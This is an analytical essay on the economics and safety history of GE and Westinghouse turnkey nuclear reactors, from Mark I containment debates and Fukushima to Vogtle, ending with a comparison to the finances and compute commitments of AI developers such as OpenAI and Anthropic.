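The building at Three Mile Island was a large "dry" containment, which withstands an accident mainly by being roomy and strong. All seven of General Electric's turnkey reactors, and the three at Browns Ferry, had a smaller containment that the company later called the Mark I. A steel shell shaped like a light bulb surrounds the reactor, and pipes connect the shell to a doughnut-shaped tank partly filled with water. If a reactor pipe breaks, steam rushes into the tank and condenses. Water takes up far less room than steam, so the pressure stays low and the builder can use a smaller, weaker structure.

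That made the plant look cheaper at a time when a few dollars per kilowatt could decide a sale. It also meant that the containment worked only if steam passed through the water, because steam that went straight to the air space above it would not condense.

*Bypass Effects in GE Pressure Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1971) described how this might happen. The problem was a small leak that grew, rather than a break that was large from the start. The small leak would slowly raise the pressure in the bulb, and steam leaking past the pool would raise it in the tank as well. If the leak then became large, which is how designers expected big breaks to develop, the new surge would add to the pressure that had already built up. The containment might rupture, and the plant could lose the pool of water that supplied its emergency cooling.

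By September 1972, Hanauer had decided that the disadvantages of pressure-suppression containments outweighed the benefits. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) proposed that the AEC discourage the design and stop accepting it in new applications after about two years. Inspectors had recently found five valves stuck partly open at Quad Cities 2, one of the turnkey plants. A valve stuck open would let steam bypass the pool, and the instruments meant to detect this had failed to do so. The staff had also reexamined General Electric's ten-year-old test results and concluded that the company had misread them, and that the AEC had made the same mistake when it accepted them. Hydrogen was another danger because the same amount made a richer mixture in a smaller space, so operators had to fill the early designs with nitrogen to prevent an explosion.

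Hanauer granted that the pool would trap some radioactive material but found General Electric's figure, a factor of 30,000, hard to believe. He also questioned whether the design saved much money once all its extra equipment was counted.

Joseph Hendrie, a senior official on the licensing staff who later became chairman of the NRC, answered five days later. Hendrie (1972) called a ban attractive in some ways and praised the "brute simplicity" of dry containments. But he argued that everyone in the field had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing course now "could well be the end of nuclear power". It would cast doubt on plants already running and might make others under review impossible to license. The AEC did not adopt the ban.

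Hendrie's short note shows how earlier sales could constrain a regulator. He objected to the consequences of acting on Hanauer's technical points but did not answer the points themselves. Those consequences were serious because utilities had already bought so many of these plants. If the AEC had asked General Electric for a different containment in 1965, it would have had to argue with only one company.

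Reviewers followed up on individual faults. By March 1975 the ACRS considered the valve problem in the older designs resolved by regular inspection and testing. General Electric then ran large-scale tests for a newer containment and found forces that it had not explicitly allowed for in the Mark I, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. Air and steam suddenly forced into the pool could move the water violently enough to strain the tank.

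On February 2, 1976, three General Electric nuclear engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned and publicly declared that nuclear plants were unsafe. Bridenbaugh's later criticism of the Mark I concerned these same forces. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had owners analyze each plant and make changes, and its *Mark I Short Term Program* records that the staff accepted them all. A longer program followed, and the staff published its evaluation in 1980.

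These repairs dealt with the accident the designers had planned for, in which emergency cooling works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later considered what would happen if emergency cooling failed. Its *Containment Performance* discusses ways to release pressure, supply water from other sources and control molten debris, and notes the danger of a long loss of electric power. In 1989 the NRC asked Mark I owners to install strong vent pipes so that operators could let gas out before the containment burst.

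### Fukushima Daiichi

Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had Mark I containments. Histories of the plant describe unit 1, which opened in 1971, as a turnkey sale by General Electric to Tokyo Electric Power. This is consistent with General Electric's June 1966 announcement, which withdrew firm prices only in the United States.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators. Without power for cooling, the cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The hot fuel tubes produced hydrogen, which no pool of water can condense, and pressure inside the containments rose well beyond what they were designed for. The nitrogen prevented explosions inside the containments, but hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which held ordinary air, and three of those buildings exploded. The containments released enough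 radioactive material to force more than 100,000 people from their homes.

Hanauer's memorandum attracted new attention after Fukushima, and he had been right that a small containment would cope badly with hydrogen. The same amount of gas at the same temperature adds five times as much pressure in a containment with one-fifth of the space. His main worry, though, had been steam bypassing the pool, which was not the main problem at Fukushima. A large dry containment would have given operators more time, but it might also have failed after days without cooling.

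The turnkey contract for Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi mattered less to the 2011 accident than the plant's design and site. Toshiba and Hitachi supplied some of the other reactors with the same type of containment. The flood reached Unit 1's emergency generators because they were in a basement, and a turnkey buyer may have had little say in that layout. But Tokyo Electric then had forty years to move the generators or build a higher seawall, and Japan's regulators could have required either during that time.

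American plants of the same type had not faced a comparable test. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 23 Mark I reactors operating in the United States in 2011, and 12 other boiling-water reactors that used later versions of pressure suppression. The NRC ordered stronger vents and portable emergency equipment in 2012. This was arguably safety review catching up again, some 45 years after utilities ordered the plants.

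### How much a good record proves

No American commercial reactor has had a large release of radioactive material. Defenders of the 1960s program take this as evidence that its method worked, with engineers building in margins, reviewers looking for weaknesses, and owners fixing what they found. The sudden break of a main pipe, much argued over, has never happened at a commercial light-water reactor, and LOFT's results suggest that emergency cooling would probably have handled it.

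The record is less informative than it looks, because large accidents were always expected to be rare. A hundred reactors running for forty years amount to 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor has a probability *p* of a large release in any year, the chance of none in *N* reactor-years is about *e*^(−*pN*).

| Assumed chance of a large release, per reactor-year | Average time between releases, with 100 reactors | Chance of none in 4,000 reactor-years |
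|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 2% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20 years | 14% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 200 years | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 years | over 99% |

A clean record makes the first of these rates very unlikely. It is only weak evidence against the second, which few people would accept, and it can hardly distinguish the third from the fourth. The table also treats every reactor-year as alike, although by 2010 owners had changed the cooling limits, cables, containment and training at a plant that was running in 1970. The record is therefore much better evidence about plants as owners rebuilt and ran them than about the plants that General Electric and Westinghouse sold.

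Critics can accept all of those improvements and still object to their timing. Most came after utilities had committed themselves, when changes cost far more, and several came only after a fire or an accident had revealed the need. Chance also helped limit the harm at Three Mile Island, where the core was new and held less long-lived radioactive material than an old one would have, and the containment was one of the larger types. But it can be unfair to call the outcome luck, since engineers provide strong containments and spare pumps for accidents they have not foreseen.

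Fukushima does not settle the dispute either. The accident showed that a core melt in a Mark I plant can cause a large release, but an American plant with a different site, equipment and operators might have kept its power. Neither country's record can show whether it was reasonable to approve a reactor in 1966, because outcomes depend on luck as well as on how carefully the decision was made.

What officials wrote at the time is better evidence on that question than what happened later, but it needs careful reading. In August 1980, after critics had used his notes against him, Hendrie told a Senate subcommittee chairman in a letter that he had written them for colleagues who already knew the background. He said that they were often cryptic, and that in them he sometimes attempted humor and even showed some bad temper. His remark about the end of nuclear power may have been partly exasperation.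 But Hanauer's memorandum was a considered argument with a definite proposal, and he wrote it when all but one or two of the turnkey plants were already running.

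## Who paid, and whether the strategy succeeded

General Electric and Westinghouse lost about a billion dollars on the turnkey plants, but others paid far more for the reactors that followed. Electricity customers covered most of the overruns, and taxpayers covered part of the cost of unfinished plants. People often disagree about whether the strategy worked because they count different groups' gains and losses.

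### Overruns and canceled plants

A utility that finished a reactor without a price guarantee could usually put the whole cost into its rate base. The plants ordered in 1967 and finished by January 1977 cost an average of $217 per kilowatt more than utilities had first estimated. At a yearly charge of 12 percent and 7,000 hours of operation a year, that overrun adds 3.7 mills to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. This is almost as much as the total cost per kilowatt-hour that Jersey Central had expected at Oyster Creek.

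Many customers probably still gained, because fossil fuel had become much more expensive by the time the plants opened. In *Florida Power & Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1987), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit noted that two Westinghouse reactors at Turkey Point, Florida, had brought "considerable savings" to the utility and its customers.

Customers who paid for a canceled plant got no electricity from it. By the end of 1982, utilities had canceled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). They had spent about $10 billion on these reactors, nearly 7 percent of what they spent on building power plants of all kinds from 1972 on. Six reactors belonging to publicly owned utilities accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion.

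Most of the canceled reactors were ordered in the early 1970s, not during the boom of 1966 and 1967, so turnkey prices were at most an indirect cause. The slowdown in demand mattered more. Electricity use had grown 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, and many utilities assumed that trend would continue. It then grew only 2.6 percent a year through 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*. Utilities also canceled coal plants, though fewer than half as many.

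Utilities were also short of money. By 1981 the average utility's stock sold for about 70 percent of the book value of its assets. Selling new shares at that price to pay for a reactor reduced the value of existing shares. This reversed the old incentive to enlarge the rate base and gave utilities good reason to stop building.

State commissions then decided who would pay for the abandoned plants. They usually let the utility recover its spending from customers over several years, most often ten, without earning a return on the unrecovered balance. Suppose a utility has spent $100 million and collects $10 million a year for ten years. If its investors could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, those payments are worth about $61 million at the start. The investors lose the other $39 million or so, less what the utility saves in tax by writing off the plant.

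The Energy Information Administration estimated how this method would divide the cost of a typical canceled reactor. The table gives its middle estimates.

| Recovery period | Investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5 years | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 10 years | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 years | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Taxpayers paid so much because the write-off reduced the utility's income tax. The agency pointed out that this made canceling even a plant well under way more attractive. It also said that customers and taxpayers, who bore most of the cost, "had little or no control" over the decision to build. That weakens the argument that utilities were the right companies to bear cost risk.

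Some states treated investors differently. New York let utilities recover the whole loss from customers. Oregon's voters had barred utilities from charging for property that was not in service, so the state's regulator made shareholders absorb the loss. Publicly owned utilities had no shareholders, so their customers had to pay unless the utility defaulted. The Washington Public Power Supply System defaulted in 1983 on $2.25 billion of bonds for two canceled reactors. Later in the 1980s, commissions also judged billions of dollars of spending on finished reactors imprudent and refused to let utilities charge customers for it.

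### The promise of cheap uranium

The makers also used fuel guarantees to sell reactors. Cohen notes in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979) that these guarantees outlasted the turnkey contracts. At Turkey Point, Westinghouse agreed to supply uranium at a fixed price for the first ten years and to take away the spent fuel if the utility wished.

Cheap fuel was the main attraction of a reactor, and guaranteeing it seemed inexpensive because uranium had sold for about $6 to $8 a pound for more than a decade. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9*, an excerpt from a critical history by Kennedy Maize, Westinghouse at first covered its promises with fixed-price contracts from uranium suppliers, but stopped doing so in 1972. From then on it owed customers uranium that it neither owned nor had arranged to buy, and it would lose money if the price rose.

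The chairman of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (1976) told a hearing that the price of uranium had gone from $6 a pound to about $41 in roughly three years. An international cartel of producers had been trying to raise the price, but reactor orders also increased demand. Westinghouse's reactor sales thus made its promises to supply fuel more expensive to keep.

On September 8, 1975, Westinghouse told its customers that it would not honor their uranium contracts in full. It relied on a rule of commercial law that excuses a seller if delivery becomes impracticable because of an event both sides had assumed would not happen. Early the next year it agreed to share out the 14.9 million pounds it had in stock or on order, which left it about 60 million pounds short. *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* puts the average contract price at $9.50 a pound, when uranium cost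 $40 on the open market. At those prices, Westinghouse would have lost about $1.8 billion by covering the shortfall. The same source gives an estimate of $2 billion, about twice what both makers together had lost on turnkey plants.

The Tennessee Valley Authority sued first, and others followed. In October 1978, Robert Merhige, the federal judge hearing most of the cases, ruled that the higher price did not excuse Westinghouse. But he told the utilities that they were not entitled to "anything near the full measure" of what they were asking, and pressed both sides to settle. The Richmond Times-Dispatch reported that by January 1980 Westinghouse had reached final or tentative settlements in 15 of 17 suits.

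The value of these settlements is hard to establish. The TVA valued its own at $130 million, while Westinghouse put the cost at $36 million. Part of the gap was real, because the deal included mineral rights that were more useful to the TVA, which already held adjacent land, than to Westinghouse. After a profit of $243 million in 1978, Westinghouse lost $74 million in 1979, mostly because of the uranium settlements. It recovered some of the cost by suing uranium producers. By April 1981, according to Multinational Monitor (1981), it had won more than $100 million in settlements, along with favorable terms on 23 million pounds of uranium.

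The promise to remove spent fuel also failed. Westinghouse had expected a plant in South Carolina to reprocess the fuel, but the plant's owner backed out in 1974, and President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977. A trial judge at one point assigned the cost of permanent disposal to the Florida utility, assuming it could recover the money from its customers. The appeals court eventually excused Westinghouse from the obligation.

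### Whether light water won too early

The turnkey contracts may also have done harm that no one's accounts show. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that early adoption had committed the world to light-water reactors before anyone had properly tested the alternatives.

The argument depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Builders gain practice, suppliers set up factories, engineers and regulators learn the design, and cautious buyers can see it working. Suppose the first plant of design A costs 100 and the first plant of design B costs 110, but each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of A by 10 percent and the cost of B by 20 percent. Once buyers have built eight plants of design A, the eighth costs 73. The next buyer will choose A again because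 a first B still costs 110. If the same eight buyers had chosen B, the eighth plant would have cost only 56. Buyers can therefore miss the better design even when each of them makes a sensible decision.

In Cowan's account, light-water reactors got their lead from the US Navy, which chose them for submarines and paid for much of their early development. When utilities began buying reactors, only light-water reactors were ready. Turnkey prices then turned that technical lead into orders. In 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design, and it went on to build most of its fleet from a Westinghouse design under license.

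Settling on light water was a costly mistake only if one of the rival designs was better, and the evidence for that is weak. Britain came closest to testing it. In 1965 its generating board chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor for Dungeness B over American light-water designs. The station did not produce electricity until 1983. Britain built fourteen such reactors and exported none, and its next large plant, Sizewell B, used a pressurized-water reactor, which is a light-water design. Defenders of the gas-cooled reactor can argue that three groups of companies built the early stations to different designs, so nobody got much practice with any of them. That explains the poor results, but it doesn't show that better management would have made the reactors cheaper than light-water ones.

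Canada's reactors did better. They use heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so they can run on natural uranium. Canada built more than twenty and sold others to countries including South Korea, Argentina, Romania and China. An alternative to light water could therefore survive with government support and a home market. But heavy-water plants were not obviously cheaper, and the four reactors at Darlington, Ontario, cost about twice what their owner had estimated when construction began. Ontario is now building a General Electric boiling-water reactor at the same site, which could be due to lock-in or to light water being the better choice.

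American utilities also had an alternative. In 1965, General Atomics sold a Colorado utility a gas-cooled reactor, Fort St. Vrain, which broke down often and closed in 1989.

The cost record is also hard to reconcile with increasing returns, which should have made light-water plants cheaper as utilities built more of them. In the United States, they became more expensive. Builders did learn from experience, as Mooz found, but other changes outweighed the savings. Light water therefore probably owed its position more to buyers' confidence and to the suppliers already in business than to savings from experience. Cowan makes a strong case that light water had a head start, but a much weaker one that the world chose an inferior reactor.

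### What the makers got for their losses

If adoption encourages further adoption, selling below cost at the start can make sense. In one respect the strategy did what General Electric and Westinghouse wanted, because a market appeared within three years and they dominated it. According to Maize, 48 of the country's operating reactors in 2005 were Westinghouse designs and 35 were General Electric's, together about four-fifths of the fleet. More than 90 reactors still supply close to a fifth of American electricity. Utilities ordered all of them by the mid-1970s, except for two new units at Vogtle, in Georgia. The fleet also gave the makers decades of work supplying fuel, parts and repairs.

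From 1966 through 1968, the two companies took about 43 orders without a price guarantee. To recover $1 billion in turnkey losses from those orders alone, they would have needed a profit of about $23 million on each. At the average estimate for 1967 orders, an entire 800-megawatt plant would cost $118 million, and the reactor maker supplied only part of it. A profit that large was never likely, so the strategy depended on many more orders, or on sales of fuel and services.

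The orders came, but utilities later dropped many of them. Joskow and Baughman (1975), in *The Future of the U. S. Nuclear Energy Industry*, called the financial future of the country's five reactor makers "doubtful" and expected two or three to leave the market unless they found more customers abroad. Utilities ordered only 13 more reactors after 1975 and canceled or indefinitely postponed all of them. As of 1984, they had ordered none since 1978. Selling fuel should have been a steady business, but it nearly ruined Westinghouse.

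Utilities also sued Westinghouse over steam generators that they said were defective. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of nuclear power, counts at least 14 such suits in *Public Interest Groups Reach Settlement to Unseal Court Documents* and puts the cost of replacing the generators at $150 million to $200 million per reactor. One suit failed in December 1994, when a jury found that Westinghouse had not committed fraud in supplying steam generators to Duquesne Light and its partners, who had sought $350 million, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Westinghouse Cleared in Nuclear Reactor Case* (1995).

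The contracts helped create an industry, but probably did not make money for the companies that paid for them, at least in the first fifteen years. Much of the benefit went to customers, who got electricity from plants that have run far longer than their buyers expected, and to competing makers, which sold reactors without having paid for the demonstrations. It is also uncertain how much the low prices helped, since utilities might have bought reactors anyway a few years later, when they could have seen large ones running.

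### Vogtle and Summer

Westinghouse tried fixed prices again about forty years later. In 2008 the owners of Vogtle and of the Summer plant in South Carolina each ordered two AP1000s, a new 1,100-megawatt pressurized-water design, from Westinghouse and a construction partner. The contracts fixed the price of much of the work or tied it to agreed rates of inflation. In late 2015, with both projects behind schedule and the companies arguing over who should pay, Westinghouse bought its partner's nuclear construction business and took responsibility for the whole job. Summer's owners then used an option to fix the price of nearly all the remaining work.

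Westinghouse had badly underestimated the labor needed to build the Vogtle and Summer reactors, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Its Japanese parent, Toshiba, had guaranteed part of its obligations and paid about $3.7 billion to Vogtle's owners and $2.2 billion to Summer's. Summer's owners abandoned their reactors in July 2017, after spending about $9 billion, and their customers are still paying for them. Vogtle's owners took over management of the construction and finished in 2024. The project cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Georgia's utility commission let the largest owner, Georgia Power, charge customers for about $7.6 billion of its share, and the company's shareholders absorbed more than $2 billion.

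Rothwell had suggested in 1992 that fixed prices might return if the government approved standard designs in advance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done that for the AP1000. But an approved design is much less detailed than the drawings a crew needs to pour concrete and hang pipe, and engineers were still working on the drawings after construction began. The builders also had little recent practice, since American companies had started almost no reactors in thirty years.

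The buyers were also less protected than those in the 1960s. General Electric and the old Westinghouse were large industrial companies that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars on reactors and still deliver them. The Westinghouse of 2017 did little except nuclear work. Two projects bankrupted it, and its guarantee failed when the buyers most needed it, as had happened with uranium.

### Who carries the risk now

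In the latest American deals, governments take on much of the early risk. In 2025 the Commerce Department and Westinghouse's owners announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion of new reactors. In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans to buy parts for up to ten AP1000s, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). The parts include pressure vessels and turbines, which the reactors' owners must order years in advance.

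Westinghouse and a utility or energy company would jointly own each two-reactor project, and each owner would have to commit $500 million before drawing on the loan. If five projects went ahead and borrowed the full amount, the government would be lending $3.50 for every dollar the companies had committed. The parts would have a fixed price, which would protect the owners against one source of overruns. But the announced terms do not assign responsibility for construction overruns, which were the largest at Vogtle and Summer. As a part owner, Westinghouse would presumably bear some of them, so it would have a reason to care about the final cost even though it has not promised to pay all of it.

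A larger plan followed on October 1, 2026. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) describes a $120 billion framework under which South Korea would help build eight reactors in the United States, two of them Korean-designed. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026) calls the framework non-binding. The two governments have agreed to cooperate on a $10 billion advance payment by the end of the year, mainly for parts, but have not settled the sites or commercial terms.

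Westinghouse could profit even from the two Korean-designed units. According to Cameco, which owns 49 percent of Westinghouse, the framework contemplates a one-time waiver under a 2025 intellectual property settlement to allow their construction. Cameco expects Westinghouse to receive about $2 billion of value per reactor in return, through licensing, engineering work and fuel supply. This is closer to the business the reactor makers hoped for in the 1960s, with income from the technology and its fuel and less exposure to construction costs.

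The framework sets aside $100 billion for construction, before interest, and $20 billion as a reserve. This is an improvement on 1966, when utilities allowed little for overruns. But both Vogtle and the finished plants from the 1967 orders cost about two and a half times their first estimates. Those comparisons include inflation, and Vogtle's includes financing, so they somewhat overstate the risk. The AP1000 design is also now finished, and two of the reactors are running in the United States. Even so, an overrun half as bad as Vogtle's would cost more than three times the reserve, and the governments have not yet announced who would pay the rest.

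## Whether AI companies sell and spend as the reactor makers did

Like the reactor makers, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, sell a new technology in a hurry and spend heavily before they know how much customers will buy. This comparison draws on histories of the turnkey era and on AI companies' accounts, which are recent and incomplete. The best-documented companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

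### Where the losses come from

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Anthropic had higher revenue and a much smaller loss.

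| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result | about −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Operating result without pay in shares and some other charges | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not fully comparable. Dina notes that when a cloud partner sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the sale as its own revenue, while OpenAI books only the part it receives from some partner sales.

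OpenAI's adjusted loss for one quarter is about as large as the reactor makers' loss on all thirteen turnkey plants, even after adjusting for the eight- to tenfold rise in consumer prices since then. OpenAI's revenue covered about 48 percent of its costs, again excluding pay in shares, while the owners of turnkey plants paid about 54 percent of what their plants cost.

General Electric lost money at Oyster Creek on a plant it had sold, while much of OpenAI's spending goes to training and research for models it has not sold yet. Serving users, or running a finished model to answer their requests, is a separate cost that grows with use. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying that cost.

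In 2024 Anthropic sold below cost. According to the investor Tunguz, it spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue, so its customers paid 52 percent of the cost, close to the turnkey figure. For 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $2.7 billion on serving users and $4.1 billion on training. Serving had become profitable, with a gross margin of 40 percent, but the remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the training cost. The projections did not capture every cost, and Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the year.

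The improvement since then has been fast. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. The earlier figure is close to the 2025 ratio with training included, so the computing costs probably include training as well as serving.

OpenAI's margins are harder to establish. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) first estimated a gross margin of 48 percent for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*. They also found that the model had not earned back its research and development costs. They later raised their estimate of the cost of serving users, and the forecasting company FutureSearch gives the group's margin estimate as near 30 percent. OpenAI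 lost $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to figures relayed by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Loss leaders or early investment

One way to tell a loss leader from an investment is to check whether the company's losses grow as it sells more. General Electric lost more with every turnkey plant it sold at that price, while an AI developer with a positive gross margin loses less as it sells more.

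Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and $70 million on computing for every $100 million of revenue. It loses $70 million on revenue of $100 million, breaks even at about $333 million, and makes a profit of $20 million at $400 million. If a loss leader is a product sold for less than the computing needed to serve it, most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sold in 2025 was not one. Free versions are closer to loss leaders, since the developer pays to serve users in the hope that some will subscribe.

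The objection is that a model doesn't stay competitive for long. A reactor design could sell for a decade, while an AI developer has to train a better model within months or lose customers, so training is a regular cost of staying in business. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's computing spending at about fourfold a year. If the next model in the example costs $400 million to train, the developer needs more than $1.3 billion of revenue to break even. The early loss was an investment only if sales grow that fast. The reactor makers had a similar problem when they kept moving to larger plants before recovering their losses on the smaller ones.

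Competition is also pushing prices down, as it did after Oyster Creek. Dina reports that aggressive price cuts helped OpenAI's sales recover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced its growth by about a tenth. When costs are falling too, a price cut is weak evidence that a company is selling below cost.

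Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argued in March that current prices are subsidies, like Amazon's early low prices and free shipping, and will end once public shareholders demand profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counters that Anthropic is already profitable and has spent very little of the money it raised. Anthropic's results since March support Mowshowitz. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and its third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's results fit the Axios argument better, although heavy research spending could produce the same loss even if OpenAI did not subsidize paying customers. Accounts that separated free use, paid use and training would show whether paying customers are subsidized.

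### Commitments ahead of demand

The bandwagon market has a closer counterpart in data centers. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, almost eight times the figure a year earlier. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data center leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years. The total also includes unrelated items, such as consumer hardware and content licenses.

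Anthropic's commitments are larger relative to its size. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives a total of $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it for computing. That is thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over twenty years, however, the commitments come to about $45 billion a year, which is less than current revenue.

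Anthropic told investors that computing rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, which is a good reason to sign such contracts. But the deals secure Anthropic's supply and not its sales, so it would lose money if demand fell or computing became much cheaper. Westinghouse got into trouble the opposite way, by committing to sell uranium it had not secured.

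AI companies know more about their technology than the utilities of 1967 did. Utilities ordered large reactors before any had run, whereas AI developers already operate large data centers and have paying customers. Their main uncertainty is future demand, so a better comparison is with the utilities of the early 1970s, whose forecasts of electricity use proved far too high. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Even the slower rate would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but nobody can safely project it over a twenty-year contract.

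If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic's shareholders would lose first. Seven contracts that Tully examined accounted for about $630 billion of its commitments, and it cannot cancel about $441 billion of that, or 70 percent. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a third of the amount it cannot cancel.

Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and these suppliers would bear the loss if it could not pay. They also resell its models, so they could lose a customer and a product at once. Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, as General Electric was, but spending on AI has already pushed their free cash flow below zero. Oracle plans to reduce its own outlay through supplier financing and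 customer prepayments, which would spread the risk further. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, and in that respect they resemble Westinghouse in 2017 more than General Electric in 1966.

Utilities could pass most reactor overruns on to their customers. An AI developer has no rate base and no captive customers, so its investors are more exposed than a utility's were and have more reason to question its forecasts. The public could still bear some of the cost, because business losses reduce tax bills, as they did for canceled reactors. And if a utility builds power plants for data centers that later close, its regulators may let it charge its remaining customers for the plants.

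An unwanted data center should be worth more than a half-finished reactor, since another company could rent it. But Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, and this equipment loses value as better versions appear.

### Costs that fall while spending rises

The sharpest economic difference between the two industries is that reactors cost more than expected after the early sales, while AI has become cheaper. The plants that utilities ordered in 1967 and finished by early 1977 cost about 75 percent more than first estimated, after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy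 fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

That example is a 750-fold drop, far faster than the average rate, so the result depends heavily on the task chosen. An earlier study by the same group, described by Dubach in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, found a median decline of 50-fold a year, with a range from 9-fold to 900-fold. Even a 9-fold yearly decline is steep, whereas reactor costs were rising.

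These studies largely measure what customers pay, so treating them as evidence of costs could repeat the mistake utilities made with turnkey prices. Subsidy could explain some of the decline, but not most of it. A company that starts selling at half its cost halves its price only once. If subsidy alone cut prices 13-fold two years in a row, the company would end up charging less than 1 percent of its cost. Anthropic's gross margin also rose from 2024 to 2025, whereas a growing subsidy would have reduced it.

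A seller that has priced too low can still become profitable if its costs fall. If a service costs twice its price to provide, and the cost falls 13-fold a year, the seller breaks even in a little over three months without raising the price. General Electric also counted on its costs falling as it gained experience, but it expected them to fall much more slowly. AI developers can also apply improvements more easily. They can use a new way to run a model with less computing for every customer within days, whereas each reactor needed its own crew, drawings and inspections.

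Total spending can still rise, because it depends on use as well as price. A company that pays $1 each for 1,000 tasks spends $1,000. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, to about 8 cents, and the company then finds 30,000 tasks worth doing, it spends about $2,300. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic can keep growing if use rises faster than the price per token falls. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit by which developers usually charge.) So far it has. By September 2026, customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

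The 13-fold decline applies to a fixed level of ability, but many customers also move to a better model instead of buying last year's abilities for less, and the best models remain expensive to train and run. Utilities would have been in a similar position if, in 1975, they could have bought a 1965 reactor for almost nothing but nearly all wanted a 1975 one.

Falling costs help buyers more reliably than sellers. A developer that spends billions on a model has to earn the money back before a rival offers the same ability for a fraction of the price. The owner of a finished reactor did not face the risk that a competitor would build the same plant a year later for a thirteenth of the cost.

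### Customers who can leave

A utility that ordered a reactor was choosing its equipment for decades, and once construction began, it had to finish the plant or write off the money it had spent. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A company that uses Claude through its own software can often send the same requests to another developer's model within days.

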